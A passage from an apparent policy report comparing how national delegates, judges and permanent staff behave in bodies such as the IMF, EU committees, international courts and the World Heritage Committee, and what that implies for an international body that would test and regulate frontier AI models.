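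The council did not vote on any of these names. Governments could dispute them afterwards but could not remove them, whereas they could have removed names from a draft resolution. Members also used the findings as a basis for suspending Syria's voting rights in April 2021, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. It was the first time the organisation had done this to a member.

The effect on Syria itself is much harder to see. Its government denied everything and still kept the team out. Reports of chemical attacks became rare after the spring of 2018, but the United States, Britain and France had bombed Syrian chemical sites that April, and the government was by then winning the war with conventional weapons. Syria began to cooperate properly only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new authorities, who had no reason to protect the officers the investigators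 had blamed, invited the inspectors in.

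## National officials who live at headquarters or swear independence

Most of the IAEA's governors live in Vienna, near the agency's staff, but still vote as their governments instruct, so proximity evidently does not make them independent. People who distrust national officials often propose moving them to headquarters, hoping they will come to share its outlook, or giving them a formal duty to be independent. Both proposals are easy to confuse with creating a resident non-national organ, whose members answer to the organisation. Under either proposal, national officials still make the decisions, and most of them still have a career at home to think about.

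### The quarrel at Savannah

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that run short of foreign currency and reviews its members' economic policies. Governments choose the directors on its executive board, who live in Washington. The founders argued over this arrangement at the Fund's first meeting, in Savannah, Georgia, in March 1946. Delegates from 38 member countries attended, according to *80 Years Since the Inaugural IMF Meeting* (Jonas, 2026).

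The economist John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, wanted the Fund's directors to be senior people from treasuries and central banks who worked part-time. They would meet occasionally to settle general policy, while an international staff ran the Fund from day to day. Martinez-Diaz (2008), in *Executive Boards in International Organizations*, explains that Keynes wanted to play down the directors' role as national delegates. He thought people of such standing could take an independent position when they needed to.

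Harry Dexter White, the US Treasury official behind the American plan for the Fund, wanted full-time directors who spoke for their governments and took part in every decision on loans and exchange rates. The Fund's charter, agreed at Bretton Woods in 1944, left room for both views. It said the directors would "function in continuous session" but meet only as often as the Fund's business required.

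The two sides also disagreed about money. Keynes wanted members to be able to borrow more or less automatically, which an international staff could have handled. The United States, the largest contributor, wanted to be able to refuse loans to countries with bad policies. The Americans therefore wanted directors at headquarters so that governments could control the staff, and they did not want to loosen the directors' ties to their capitals.

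The directors would work full time, so a committee proposed paying them $17,000 a year after tax, more than members of the American cabinet earned. Keynes thought this monstrous. At a private meeting he implied that White, who was about to become the American director, was arguing for his own salary. The Americans won on this as on everything else. The US Treasury secretary, Fred Vinson, "got exactly what he wanted", according to Time's *Banking Bad Start*.

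For a while the board worked a little as Keynes had hoped. Its first members had held senior posts at home, and slow, expensive communications gave them some freedom from their governments. Many also missed meetings, and Martinez-Diaz cites a count from the 1940s in which only three directors attended more than three quarters of them. Fax machines and email later let a ministry read the same papers as its director and send instructions at once.

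### Officers of the Fund and representatives of states

Some lawyers regard the directors as officers of the Fund, because it pays them and only it can lift their legal immunity for official acts. But under the charter, the managing director, who heads the staff, and the staff owe their duty "entirely to the Fund", while the directors have no such duty. Each director casts the votes of one country or a group of countries, and those votes are weighted mainly by the countries' financial contributions.

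*Governance of the IMF* (2008), a report by the Fund's Independent Evaluation Office, found that 19 of the board's 24 directors in 2006 had come straight from a finance ministry, a central bank or another part of government. The directors' average age was 53, so many could expect another job at home. Between 1990 and 2007, half of directors served less than 23 months, although some had been deputies first. Board members told the evaluators that a new director needs six months to a year to become fully effective. A typical director therefore had only 11 to 17 months of fully effective work.

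The evaluators also surveyed current board members and those who had served since 2000, and 57 per cent replied. More than half reported an occasional conflict between representing their governments and upholding the Fund's interests. In interviews, directors said this happened mostly on administrative or minor policy questions. They may not feel torn on larger matters because they treat their government's position as settled, which seems more likely than that national and common interests seldom clash there. The evaluators found that all directors clearly understood their role as representatives but were less sure of their status as officers of the Fund.

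In 1979, the Palestine Liberation Organization asked to attend the IMF's annual meeting as an observer. *Managing the Fund in a Changing World*, an official IMF history, records that seven directors, all from developing countries, supported an invitation, while nine, all from industrial countries, opposed it. The other five abstained, either because their governments had not instructed them or because the countries they represented disagreed. The directors without instructions did not use their own judgement instead, but directors may feel freer to do so on economic questions than on a diplomatic one like this, where they had little expertise to offer.

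### What the directors do with staff proposals

When a country running out of dollars asks the IMF for a loan, the staff discuss its economy with the government and agree on conditions, such as a smaller budget deficit. They write a paper, the managing director submits it to the board with a proposal, and the board discusses and eventually approves it. *The Historical Development of IMF Governance* (Mountford 2008) describes this as the basic pattern since the Fund's early decades, with the board's directors acting as a political check on the staff's technical work.

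In practice the board changes little at this stage. The Independent Evaluation Office called the board largely reactive. At a typical discussion of one country in 2006, about four of the 24 directors were present, and deputies and advisers filled the other seats. Directors increasingly sent written statements beforehand, more than 4,000 a year. The board spends much of its time on regular reviews of members' economies, yet only 20 per cent of board members thought the board added significant value to these reviews. Among senior staff, 40 per cent thought the board added nothing to the reviews or made them worse.

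Governments can influence a proposal before it reaches the board, so these figures do not necessarily mean that the staff run the Fund and the directors merely sign. The evaluators found that in a major financial crisis a small group of senior officials, often from the G7 countries, worked out the plan with the Fund's management by telephone and in private meetings, usually without minutes. The board then approved the result. Such groups existed by the early 1960s, when ten industrial countries agreed to lend the Fund extra money when it needed it. Mountford notes that any loan using this money required their ministers' consent as well as the board's.

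Randall Stone's *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (2004) supports this account. Stone followed the Fund's programmes in African countries month by month through the 1990s. When a country breaks the conditions of its loan, the Fund is supposed to stop paying until it complies. Stone found that payments resumed sooner for countries that received a lot of American aid or had close ties to France or Britain. Powerful governments apparently protected countries they favoured from rules that those same governments had approved.

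Mark Copelovitch's *Master or Servant?* (2010) examined IMF loans to 47 countries between 1984 and 2003. He measured the interests of the five largest shareholders partly by how much their banks had lent to the borrower. The loans reflected those interests when they were strong and similar, but the staff had more freedom to follow their own view when the five disagreed. National control of the Fund therefore seems to vary from case to case, even though the same kind of board approves every loan.

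Neither study can show how much the directors' presence in Washington matters, because there is no similar organization without resident directors to compare the Fund with. But the studies make it hard to argue that six decades of residence in Washington have led the directors to protect the common interest.

Residence also does not give all governments equal control of the staff. In the 2008 survey, 36 per cent of board members thought they could criticise the staff and management without repercussions only rarely or only on some issues. Among members from low-income countries, the figure was 67 per cent. A country that may soon need a loan has good reason not to annoy the people who will negotiate it. The American director, who has about 17 per cent of the votes and represents a country that does not expect to borrow, has much less reason to fear repercussions.

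Part-time directors might not have done better. The evaluators found that in organisations with part-time directors, senior officials soon began sending junior staff in their place. Part-time directors also knew less about the organisation's work. More worryingly, some interviewees thought that governments without a director at headquarters might try to get their own people appointed to the staff. If so, resident directors may help protect the staff's independence, because governments that can watch the staff openly have less need to place allies among them.

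The evaluators therefore wanted to keep a resident board, with three-year terms in place of two and less involvement in daily business. Longer terms could help directors learn the work, but Martinez-Diaz points out that they also make directors more likely to identify with the organisation, while short terms keep them loyal to their capitals. Alexandre Kafka of Brazil served for 32 years, but very few governments have wanted a director to stay close to that long.

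In 2008 the IMF's five largest shareholders appointed their own directors and could recall them at any time. Since 2016 members have elected every director, but a country that is the only member of its group still chooses its own. The change probably makes little difference to an American director who wants another job in Washington. The Independent Evaluation Office's *Governance of the IMF* (2018) reported progress, especially in giving developing countries more voice, but also some continuing problems.

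### Do officials in Brussels come to feel European?

The Fund's record is better evidence of directors' incentives than of their loyalties. Researchers have studied loyalties most closely in the European Union, where thousands of national officials attend committees. Most fly in for a meeting and leave. But the members of Coreper, the committee of national ambassadors that prepares ministers' decisions, live in Brussels and meet every week, often for years. An old German pun changes *ständiger Vertreter* (permanent representative) to *ständiger Verräter* (permanent traitor).

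Morten Egeberg's *Transcending Intergovernmentalism?* (1999) tested this suspicion with a survey of national officials who attended EU committees. Many felt some loyalty to the committees or to the EU, but more to their own governments and ministries. Egeberg attributed this to where they spent their time. Someone who works in a ministry all week and visits Brussels for a day usually sees the ministry as the main employer and the committee as part of the job.

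In *The Many Faces of EU Committee Governance* (2003), Egeberg, Schaefer and Trondal surveyed more than 200 officials from 14 member states and found that the type of committee also affected how officials saw their role. In the Council's working groups, where governments negotiate laws, officials mostly saw themselves as government representatives. In expert groups that advise the European Commission, they more often saw themselves as independent experts. The same civil servant may therefore behave differently depending on the committee's purpose, without any change in loyalty.

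Jan Beyers examined whether contact creates loyalty in *Multiple Embeddedness and Socialization in Europe* (2005), using interviews with national officials in the Council's working groups. Officials who had more contact with EU affairs did not reliably have a stronger sense of serving a European interest. Their experience in their own country, including how its politicians and ministries dealt with the EU, explained more of how they saw their role.

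Jeffrey Lewis reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Janus Face of Brussels* (2005). He interviewed Coreper's members and followed their negotiations over a directive that lets EU citizens vote in local elections wherever in the EU they live. The subject was very sensitive in some countries, and the final text contains exceptions for places with many foreign residents. Lewis found that the ambassadors expected one another to justify their demands and to help a colleague who had a real problem at home. He argued that they had come to believe in these habits while remaining loyal to their countries.

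The two findings may be consistent, because Lewis studied an unusual group. Coreper's ambassadors deal with one another on many subjects every week, mostly out of public view, while an official in one of Beyers's working groups may meet the same colleagues only on a single technical subject. So living at headquarters may matter when officials also have broad responsibilities and some privacy. But Lewis had no comparable group of ambassadors living at home, and he relied heavily on what the ambassadors told him about themselves.

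Selection is another possible explanation. A government may send people to Brussels because they already like the EU, and those who enjoy the work may stay longest. Liesbet Hooghe's *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* (2005) examined this using surveys of the European Commission's top permanent officials in 1996 and 2002. These officials worked for the Commission itself, so it should have changed their outlook if any organisation could. They supported European authority fairly strongly, but time in the Commission explained little of that support. Earlier work in national ministries, party loyalties and experience of how their own country divided power explained much more. An official from a federal country, for example, may find it natural for several levels of government to share authority.

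A good test would be to survey the same officials before they leave home and again several years later. But this would measure only what they say they feel. Officials who feel committed to Europe may still vote as instructed, and ambassadors who don't may compromise because they will need the same colleagues' support next week.

Lewis's evidence on conduct is therefore more useful than his evidence on identity. Ambassadors sometimes try to get their instructions changed. If a ministry orders its ambassador to block a text that every other country accepts, the ambassador can report that the objection has no support and will lose the country goodwill in next month's fisheries vote, and the ministry may give way. Living in Brussels makes such advice better informed and probably more persuasive.

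This helps governments draft a common rule, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a member has broken one. An ambassador who has learned to help colleagues with difficulties at home may also help a colleague whose government is at fault.

### How judges vote on their own states

International judges offer a better test of a duty of independence, because they swear to be impartial and their votes are often public. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has 15 judges from different countries. The General Assembly and the Security Council elect them to nine-year terms, and judges can seek re-election. A state that comes before the court without a judge of its own nationality may appoint one for that case.

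Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo collected the judges' votes since 1946 for *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005) and found that judges voted for their home state about 90 per cent of the time. In disputes between two states, an impartial court would favour each party about half the time on average. Judges also tended to favour states about as rich as their own, and there was weaker evidence that they favoured states with similar political systems.

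Other judges heard the same arguments but voted for those home states less often, so stronger cases probably do not explain why judges favored their own states. A judge may also side with a home state because of a shared legal education, without any wish to please the government. That would still worry the other party, but it would be harder to fix by changing the appointment rules.

In 1986 the court ruled for Nicaragua against the United States over American support for armed rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. The American judge, Stephen Schwebel, voted against the main findings, as did the British and Japanese judges. The judge Nicaragua had appointed for the case voted for them, offsetting Schwebel's vote, and Nicaragua won by 12 votes to 3. The French and Italian judges voted with the majority, so an alliance with the United States did not determine every vote.

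The European Court of Human Rights mostly hears complaints by individuals against governments. It has one judge for each member state, and the judge from the accused state normally sits on the case. In *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008), Erik Voeten used dissents to compare how judges voted on the same cases, which largely controls for differences in the strength of the complaints.

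Voeten found no evidence that judges systematically favoured their own country's allies or culturally similar countries, but some evidence that they favoured their own government, particularly when their future careers were insecure. At the time, judges served six years and needed their government to nominate them for another term. But judges from formerly communist countries were more likely than others to find violations by their own governments. Differences in the judges' own views of human rights explained more than nationality did.

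In 2010 the European court changed to a single nine-year term. Judges no longer have to please a government to keep the job, though younger ones may still want another post at home afterwards. The reform addresses the problem Voeten's evidence points to and seems more promising than a more solemn oath.

Judges are also a selected group, so their record may overstate how much an oath of independence achieves. They have usually built a reputation among lawyers, which partisan reasoning would damage, and they must publish their reasons. Governments choose them with some idea of how they will vote. In an earlier study, *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments* (2007), Voeten found that governments that favoured European integration tended to appoint judges who were readier to rule against states. A government can therefore get a sympathetic judge without instructing one, or choose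 a strict judge because it wants a strict court.

The supervisors who judged Danske Bank also had a legal duty to be independent, but they had full-time jobs running national authorities. A judge in Strasbourg gives up such a post for the length of the term. (Permanent staff also show some home bias, which comes under "When a permanent international staff changes the outcome".)

### Why UNESCO gave up independent members

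UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, began in 1946 with a board of 18 people who served in a personal capacity and were to act on behalf of the whole membership. Member states elected them partly for their knowledge of education, science or the arts. France in particular had wanted an organisation in which scholars and writers had a real say.

In 1954 the member states amended the constitution so that each person on the board also represented a government. Supporters of the change argued that the board dealt with programmes and budgets that governments paid for. A scholar on the board could approve an ambitious programme, but the scholar's own government might refuse the money a few months later. A government representative's agreement was more useful because it gave some assurance that the government would follow.

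Many members already had close links with their governments, so the amendment partly recognised existing practice. Cold War politics probably also made governments less willing to leave decisions to individuals, especially as the Soviet Union had joined earlier that year. For some decades, members were still chosen for their personal qualities but also spoke for a state. In 1991, another amendment made the states themselves the members of the board.

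Governments have not treated the judges in the same way. An international court is useful to states mainly because the losing side can believe that the judges ruled according to the law, and open government control would destroy that belief. UNESCO's board mostly had to agree on plans and get members to pay for them, so its independence benefited governments less and made its promises less reliable. A duty of independence is therefore more likely to last in a body that judges individual cases than in one that sets budgets.

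### One partial judge or fifteen cautious ones

A duty of independence can work fairly well in a court and badly on a board of regulators, as a calculation shows. Suppose 15 members decide a close case by majority, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of voting for the accused state. The state then has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If one member comes from that state and votes for it 90 per cent of the time, the state's chance of winning rises to about 58 per cent. If the opposing state also has a judge who favours it equally often, the chance returns to 50 per cent.

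Now suppose that no member has a strong bias but all 15 are slightly reluctant to condemn, as the supervisors in the Danske case may have been. If each votes for the accused state 60 per cent of the time, that state's chance of winning rises to about 79 per cent, and excluding its own member would hardly change this. These figures are only a rough guide because real members influence one another, but a slight bias shared by all members can do more harm than a strong bias in one.

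An oath can still help a member who already wants to resist a ministry, because it gives them a respectable reason to refuse an instruction. It helps much less if the member hopes for promotion from that ministry, and it does nothing about a reluctance that the whole board shares. Moving such a board to headquarters would give its members more time to study each case, but they would still be judging colleagues who might later judge them.

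## When a permanent international staff changes the outcome

Living near headquarters or taking an oath does not reliably make national officials neutral, so a lot depends on what a permanent staff can achieve against governments' wishes. The table compares cases from the sections above and adds the World Heritage Committee, a group of 21 governments that decides which cultural and natural sites go on a UNESCO list. The "governments concerned" are those with the most at stake, such as an accused country or a country that wants its site listed.

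| Case | Who gathered the facts | Who drafted | Who decided | Who paid | Did the outcome differ from what the governments concerned wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI institutes' testing guidance, 2026 | National institutes | National institutes | Members, by agreement | Member governments | No, all agreed |
| Paris AI summit, 2025 | French officials | French officials | Governments that chose to sign | France | No, the promised risk thresholds never appeared |
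| EU requests to AI developers, 2026 | AI Office | AI Office | Commission | EU budget | Too early to tell |
| UN panel on AI, 2026 | Panel members | Panel members, with UN editors | Panel members | Three governments and a private fund | Probably, on the concentration of computing power |
| Climate panel summary, 2014 | Scientists | Scientists | Governments, by consensus | Governments | No, they cut what they disliked |
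| Danske Bank, 2019 | EBA staff | EBA staff and a panel | National supervisors | EU and national supervisors | No, the finding failed |
| North Korea, 1993 | IAEA inspectors, with American photographs | Board members, from the staff's report | 35 governments | Member governments | Yes on the finding, no on access |
| Iran, 2025–26 | IAEA inspectors | Four Western governments, from the staff's report | 35 governments | Member governments | Yes on the finding, no on access |
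| Syria, 2020 | OPCW investigators | OPCW investigators | OPCW investigators | Member governments | Yes on who was to blame |
| IMF loans | Staff | Staff | Board of national directors | Mostly borrowers, through interest | Often no, when the largest shareholders agreed |
| World Heritage List, 2003–12 | Outside experts | Secretariat | 21 governments | Member governments | Usually no |

The last column involves some judgement, because governments do not always say what they want. Most of the cases are well-known disputes, so the table probably overstates how often staff and governments clash. Even so, staff seem to change what governments know more often than what governments decide, and they rarely change how the accused country behaves.

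Six conditions might explain why staff matter in some cases and not in others:

- The staff have their own access to facts.
- They can open a case and put a text before the council.
- Their decision stands unless a large majority objects.
- The state under judgement does not control their careers or budget.
- States do not know in advance which of them the staff will judge.
- The most powerful states tolerate the arrangement.

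Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, so the eleven cases here are too few to measure how much each condition adds. They can show that a condition is not enough by itself, or that staff sometimes manage without it.

### How the World Heritage Committee treats its experts

The World Heritage List involves a large number of similar decisions, unlike the single disputes. A government nominates a site, such as an old town or a coral reef, and outside experts evaluate it. ICOMOS evaluates cultural sites and IUCN evaluates natural ones. The experts can recommend that the Committee list the site, refer it back for a little more information, defer it for a major revision, or reject it. If the Committee rejects a site, the country may not propose it again.

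Bertacchini, Liuzza and colleagues (2016), in *The politicization of UNESCO World Heritage decision making*, compared these recommendations with the Committee's decisions on 290 nominations between 2003 and 2012. Their counts give this picture:

| Experts recommended | Nominations | Committee agreed | Committee was more generous | Committee was stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 159 | 154 | – | 5 |
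| Refer back | 31 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| Defer | 80 | 27 | 52 | 1 |
| Reject | 20 | 8 | 12 | – |

The Committee's decision was more favourable than the experts advised for 89 of the 131 unfavourable recommendations, or 68 per cent. It listed 213 sites, including 59 that the experts had advised against listing at that stage. If governments had simply judged the sites differently from the experts, we would expect them to have been stricter fairly often too. They were stricter only seven times, and three of those nominations came from Israel.

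The pattern makes sense if members are doing one another favours. A listing brings prestige and tourists to one country and does little harm to the others, except that the list gradually means less. Among nominations with an unfavourable recommendation, countries that depended more on tourism were more likely to get a better result. Countries with a seat on the Committee also did better, by about 15 percentage points, but this effect was statistically weak and disappeared when the researchers let the effect of delegation size vary with the recommendation.

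Bertacchini and colleagues also coded 1,790 statements that members made about other countries' nominations. Members were more likely to support a country that voted as they did in the UN General Assembly, though those votes have nothing to do with the quality of the nominated site. But Norway, Switzerland and Estonia regularly spoke up for the experts' advice.

The experts' recommendation was still by far the best predictor of the result. Other things being equal, advice to defer a site lowered its chance of immediate listing by about 69 percentage points compared with advice to list it. The experts may have been biased too, since richer countries' nominations tended to get better recommendations. The researchers think this is because richer countries can afford better preparation and conservation. That is plausible, but a poorer country on the Committee could reasonably see its own generosity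 as correcting for bias.

These experts had good information, and the secretariat put their advice before the Committee in draft decisions. But the governments on the Committee could agree to change any draft, and hardly any of them had a reason to object. Members of a council that had to approve AI models might be similarly tempted to approve a colleague's model, although the other members would share the risk from that model, whereas they share no such risk when a castle of doubtful merit is added to a list.

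### Facts and drafts

When an international staff gathers its own evidence, neither the staff nor other governments have to rely on the word of the accused government or its accuser. In the North Korean case, the inspectors' plutonium samples persuaded countries that had little reason to trust American intelligence. The Danske case shows that evidence alone is not enough. The auditors thought the EBA's staff had investigated comprehensively, but the staff's finding still got only one vote.

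Staff can sometimes get the facts without entering the country, as the OPCW's investigators did with Syria. This is harder for AI because, although outsiders can test a model once a company has released it, an unreleased model leaves no comparable evidence. A staff without a right of access would therefore tend to learn about dangers late.

The power to open a case and propose a text works mainly by making it harder for countries to avoid taking a position. After the Seoul summit, no official had the job of putting risk thresholds before ministers in Paris, so nobody had to vote against them. During the deadlock over the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the Commission wrote a compromise, and governments had to respond to it. The EBA's staff also had this power, but used it without success in the Danske case.

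The constitution of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) has the Director-General propose action, draft the budget and set the agenda, but in practice committees of government delegates have done most of this. The rules also allow majority votes on most subjects, but governments nearly always decide by consensus, which gives each of them a veto. In 1946 the large Western food producers blocked a staff plan for a world food reserve because they feared it would lower farm prices.

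*Beyond Institutional Design* by Lall (2017) compares the FAO with the World Food Programme, which delivers food aid. Each has nearly every country as a member, about 4,000 full-time staff and a council of roughly a quarter of its members. Yet in British and Australian government ratings of 50 organisations, the World Food Programme ranked eighth and the FAO fifth from the bottom.

Lall then tested the relationship between independence and performance across 53 organisations. He took performance from assessments by five governments (Britain, Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden), which covered such things as results and value for money. He also surveyed a senior official at each organisation about what its staff really did. His measure of practical autonomy adds up six items:

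- whether staff propose policies
- whether they draft the budget
- whether they prepare the council's agenda
- how far the council decides by majority rather than unanimity
- how much of the organisation's contributions come from donors other than governments
- how much of its income it earns itself

He built a second measure from the same six items as they appear in the organisations' written rules. The two measures correlated at only 0.35, which could be chance in a sample of this size. Practical autonomy was associated with better performance in almost every version of the analysis, but formal autonomy seldom had a clear relationship with it.

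This is the broadest evidence in favour of independent staff, but it has weaknesses. Governments may give more freedom to organisations that already work well, as Lall acknowledges. He tried to correct for this by predicting an organisation's autonomy from how technical its work is, but that works only if technical work does not itself affect the ratings. Heads of organisations may also exaggerate how much their staff decide. And most of the 53 bodies give aid, loans or advice, which an organisation can do well while still avoiding findings against its donors.

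### Decisions that stand by default

In most councils, a government that dislikes a proposal can defeat it by persuading enough colleagues to abstain. If a decision stands unless a large majority rejects it, abstaining can instead help it stand. In the Danske vote, 13 of the 28 supervisors voted against the finding, one voted for it, and 14 abstained or stayed away. The finding would have stood if rejection had required two thirds of all members, or 19 votes, but failed if rejection had required two thirds of the votes cast. Supervisors would probably have voted differently under a different rule, so this is only a rough guide, but how the majority is counted deserves as much attention as its size.

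The World Trade Organization (WTO) has the best-known rule of this kind. Before 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the panel's report. Since then, the members have adopted each report unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. For almost 25 years, the loser could in practice stop a ruling only through an appeal. The United States then blocked the appointment of new appeal judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear a case. A losing country can now halt its case by appealing, because the appeal cannot be heard.

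EU budget rules give a less encouraging example. In November 2003, finance ministers refused to take the next step towards penalties against France and Germany for excessive deficits, although the Commission had recommended it. In 2011 the EU changed the rule for countries that use the euro, so that a fine proposed by the Commission would stand unless a large majority of ministers rejected it within ten days. In May 2016 the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said on French television that the Commission had been lenient towards France "because it is France". Later that year, Spain and Portugal became the first countries to face a real prospect of a fine under the new rule over their deficits, and the Commission recommended a fine of zero.

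Leniency had some economic justification, since a fine makes a deficit larger. But once ministers could no longer easily stop a penalty, governments also had more reason to lobby the Commission before it proposed one. A strong default rule therefore works best when the people who make the first decision have little to fear from the country concerned.

### Careers and money

Judges on the European Court of Human Rights were more inclined to favour their own governments when their futures were insecure, and senior staff would probably respond the same way. Governments can also use money to put pressure on an organisation. From 1980 onwards, rich countries that disliked the FAO's direction reduced, delayed or withheld their contributions and sometimes threatened to leave.

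Financial independence does not guarantee political independence, however. The IMF gets most of its income from borrowers, so no single government could easily cut off its funding. Its largest shareholders still got easier treatment for countries they favoured, because they had votes on the board and access to its managers. Conversely, Britain provides the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report without any visible effect on the findings.

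The case for protecting careers and budgets therefore rests more on ordinary knowledge of how people respond to threats than on comparisons that isolate the effect of such protection. The protection would also cost little. If no country pays more than a fifth of the costs and the organisation keeps a reserve, even the largest contributor's departure would take some time to do serious damage.

### Not knowing who will be next

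In the three-state example under "What national officials on international bodies are there to do", each government had reason to accept a neutral organ as long as it did not expect to be the target too often. Similar uncertainty about who would be the target probably helped create the WTO's court system, since the large trading countries expected both to bring cases and to lose some.

A large majority of states can create a strong body to judge another state, provided that state has no veto. When OPCW members let the staff name those responsible for chemical attacks, everyone knew that Syria would be investigated first. Most of the voting members had no chemical weapons and nothing to fear.

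Once the body exists, uncertainty about the future can do harm. In the Danske case, it gave supervisors who might be judged next a reason to be lenient. Uncertainty therefore helps much more when governments write the rules than when they vote on a case. The obvious remedy is for governments to set up the body but leave individual decisions to people who do not expect to be judged themselves.

### When a powerful state objects

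*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes a choice between strict rules and wide membership. It gives the example of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, whose negotiators kept its legal obligations light so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States then left anyway, after every other member had accepted the weaker text. Cihon, Maas and Kemp expect a similar problem with AI, because the leading countries are among those least willing to accept global rules.

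A staff can publish something unwelcome to powerful states without their agreement. Russia opposed the OPCW's new powers but could not stop them. The United States voted against the members of the UN's AI panel, which then reported how much of the world's computing power is in the United States. The inspectors in Iraq publicly contradicted the US government while American troops were gathering on the border.

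None of the powerful countries in these cases changed course because of what the staff said. A finding can help other governments decide what to do, and it may embarrass the country it concerns. But the United States or China would withdraw a model only if it consented or faced pressure that few countries could apply. The condition therefore matters a great deal for compliance and much less for honest reporting. It may also matter for an organisation's survival, as it did for the WTO's appeals body.

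### The argument that staff rarely matter

In *A New Statecraft?*, Moravcsik (1999) challenged a popular account of European integration in which energetic officials such as Jean Monnet and Jacques Delors pushed reluctant governments into historic agreements. He pointed out that governments employ millions of people and have long experience of negotiating with one another, so it is not obvious why they would need a few international officials to think of compromises for them. He argued that officials without votes, money or formal powers can influence a negotiation only if they have information or ideas that the governments lack.

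He examined the European Community's five largest negotiations, from the Treaty of Rome in the 1950s to the Maastricht Treaty in the 1990s. In each, he looked at whether governments lacked something that Community officials could have supplied, such as proposals, trusted mediators or technical knowledge. He usually found plenty of governments able and willing to do the same work. He concluded that intervention by Community officials was generally "late, redundant, futile, and sometimes even counterproductive".

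The exception was the Single European Act of the 1980s, which prepared the way for the single market. In that case the officials brought together ministries and multinational companies that had not organised themselves, which governments had not managed to do. Even so, Moravcsik thought the officials' role was secondary, because they helped governments reach a more efficient agreement but did not change how its benefits were divided.

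He also made the good criticism that scholars had tended to choose successful negotiations with busy officials and then credit the officials. The same mistake is easy to make with the cases in the first table. American intelligence agencies already suspected North Korea, so even without the inspectors, the United States might have pressed it to negotiate.

His evidence covers less than the title of his article might suggest. He tested informal influence in treaty negotiations, where every government had a veto, and deliberately left out the Commission's formal powers over everyday business. Most of the six conditions concern formal powers. The governments he studied were also bargaining over a deal, while an inspectorate decides whether a government has broken one. When a government is accused of a breach, the accuser may have excellent information that nobody else believes, and a neutral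 staff can help by checking it.

For AI, his argument fits some governments much better than others. The American institute already tests many models before release, so an international staff might tell the US government little it did not already know about American models. Most countries have nothing like this capacity. A permanent staff would probably matter most to them, and to countries that have good testers but cannot be sure of access to the models.

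### Staff with aims and failures of their own

Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, worry about nearly the opposite problem. They argue that international staff have considerable power even without money or votes, because staff define the categories everyone else uses, such as who counts as a refugee or what counts as development. Governments find these decisions persuasive because they seem to follow from expertise and general rules rather than from anyone's interests.

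The same habits can make an organisation fail. Staff may become so attached to their rules that they forget what the rules are for, and this may continue for years because governments do not close organisations that perform badly. Barnett and Finnemore draw on sociology and existing case studies, so their article explains how such failures happen but does not measure how common they are.

In January 1994 the commander of the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, Roméo Dallaire, told UN headquarters that an informant had described hidden weapons and plans to kill Tutsi, and that he intended to seize the weapons. Officials in the UN Secretariat replied that this went beyond his mandate. The genocide began in April. The officials were not obeying a particular government, but they knew that the Security Council was wary of risk after American soldiers were killed in Somalia, so it is hard to separate their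 caution from the governments' reluctance.

An international staff for AI would have similar power to define terms, including what counts as a dangerous capability. It might keep using a test because the rulebook required it, long after new models could recognise it. National officials can make the same mistake, but if one national institute does, another may notice.

Lall's results are evidence against the strongest version of this worry, that organisations fail mainly because their staff escape governments' control. Across 53 organisations, the more autonomous ones performed better on average. But that average is compatible with a few terrible failures, and for frontier AI a rare failure could matter more than good performance in an ordinary year.

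Staff may also favour their own countries. Kai Gehring and Stephan Schneider, in *Towards the Greater Good?* (2018), studied the EU's commissioners for agriculture, who control a large part of its budget. A country's share of the whole EU budget rose by about one percentage point, or roughly €850 million a year, while one of its nationals held the post. Commissioners are politicians, so the result may not apply to a laboratory technician. But commissioners have a legal duty to ignore their home governments, and it evidently did not remove the bias.

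Governments behave as if the nationality of international staff matters. Paul Novosad and Eric Werker's *Who Runs the International System?* (2019) looked at the most senior posts in the UN Secretariat over about 60 years. Small, rich democracies such as the Nordic countries held far more of these posts than expected for their size, and countries that invested more in diplomacy also held more. An AI organisation could keep staff away from cases involving their own country and use teams of mixed nationality. This would be difficult because a large share of the people who can test frontier models have studied or worked in the United States or Britain.

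Companies are another source of bias. Cihon and colleagues point out that a single central body gives lobbyists one place to focus, and they cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. But they add that when there are many bodies, large companies and powerful states can afford to send people to every meeting, while small countries cannot.

### Who can overrule the staff

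International staff are unelected, so an official who wrongly withdraws a safe product may keep the job until the contract ends, whereas a minister who leaves a dangerous one on the market may lose the next election. This lack of accountability is a stronger objection for AI than for most of the work in Lall's sample. Withdrawing a leading model could cost its developer billions and take a useful tool away from millions of people. Tests can help estimate the risk, but they cannot determine how much risk is worth accepting for the benefits. Voters have a reasonable claim to decide that through their governments.

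Staff independence may depend partly on work that is hard to monitor. According to the University of Oxford's summary of his later book, Lall argues that organisations gain autonomy in practice when they have strong allies outside government and perform "discreet governance tasks". Work that governments cannot easily follow is usually hard for journalists and citizens to follow too.

National delegates are less accountable than this objection implies. The EBA kept its members' votes on Danske secret for more than two years, so nobody at home could hold them responsible. And delegates answer at most to their own citizens. A Kenyan harmed by an American model cannot vote in American elections, and an American delegate who protects the developer may be doing what American voters want.

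Governments and the staff could reduce the problem by dividing the work. Governments could agree in advance on a limit for acceptable risk, and the staff could then decide whether a particular model exceeds it, publish their reasons and defend the decision in court. The EU already does part of this, since a developer can challenge a fine under the AI Act at the EU's Court of Justice. But governments have so far failed to agree on the limits. If they leave them vague, the staff will have to make the political choice themselves, or the accused will argue, as the supervisors did in the Danske case, that the rule was too unclear for them to have broken it.

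### Which conditions survive

The best-supported condition is that the staff have independent access to facts, although Moravcsik's argument narrows this to facts that the deciding governments lack or would not believe from one another.

Staff keep the power to propose a text only where they use it. Lall's comparison of written rules with practice gives reason not to judge a new organisation by its charter. In the Danske and World Heritage cases, a well-prepared draft did not stop governments from voting together to protect one another.

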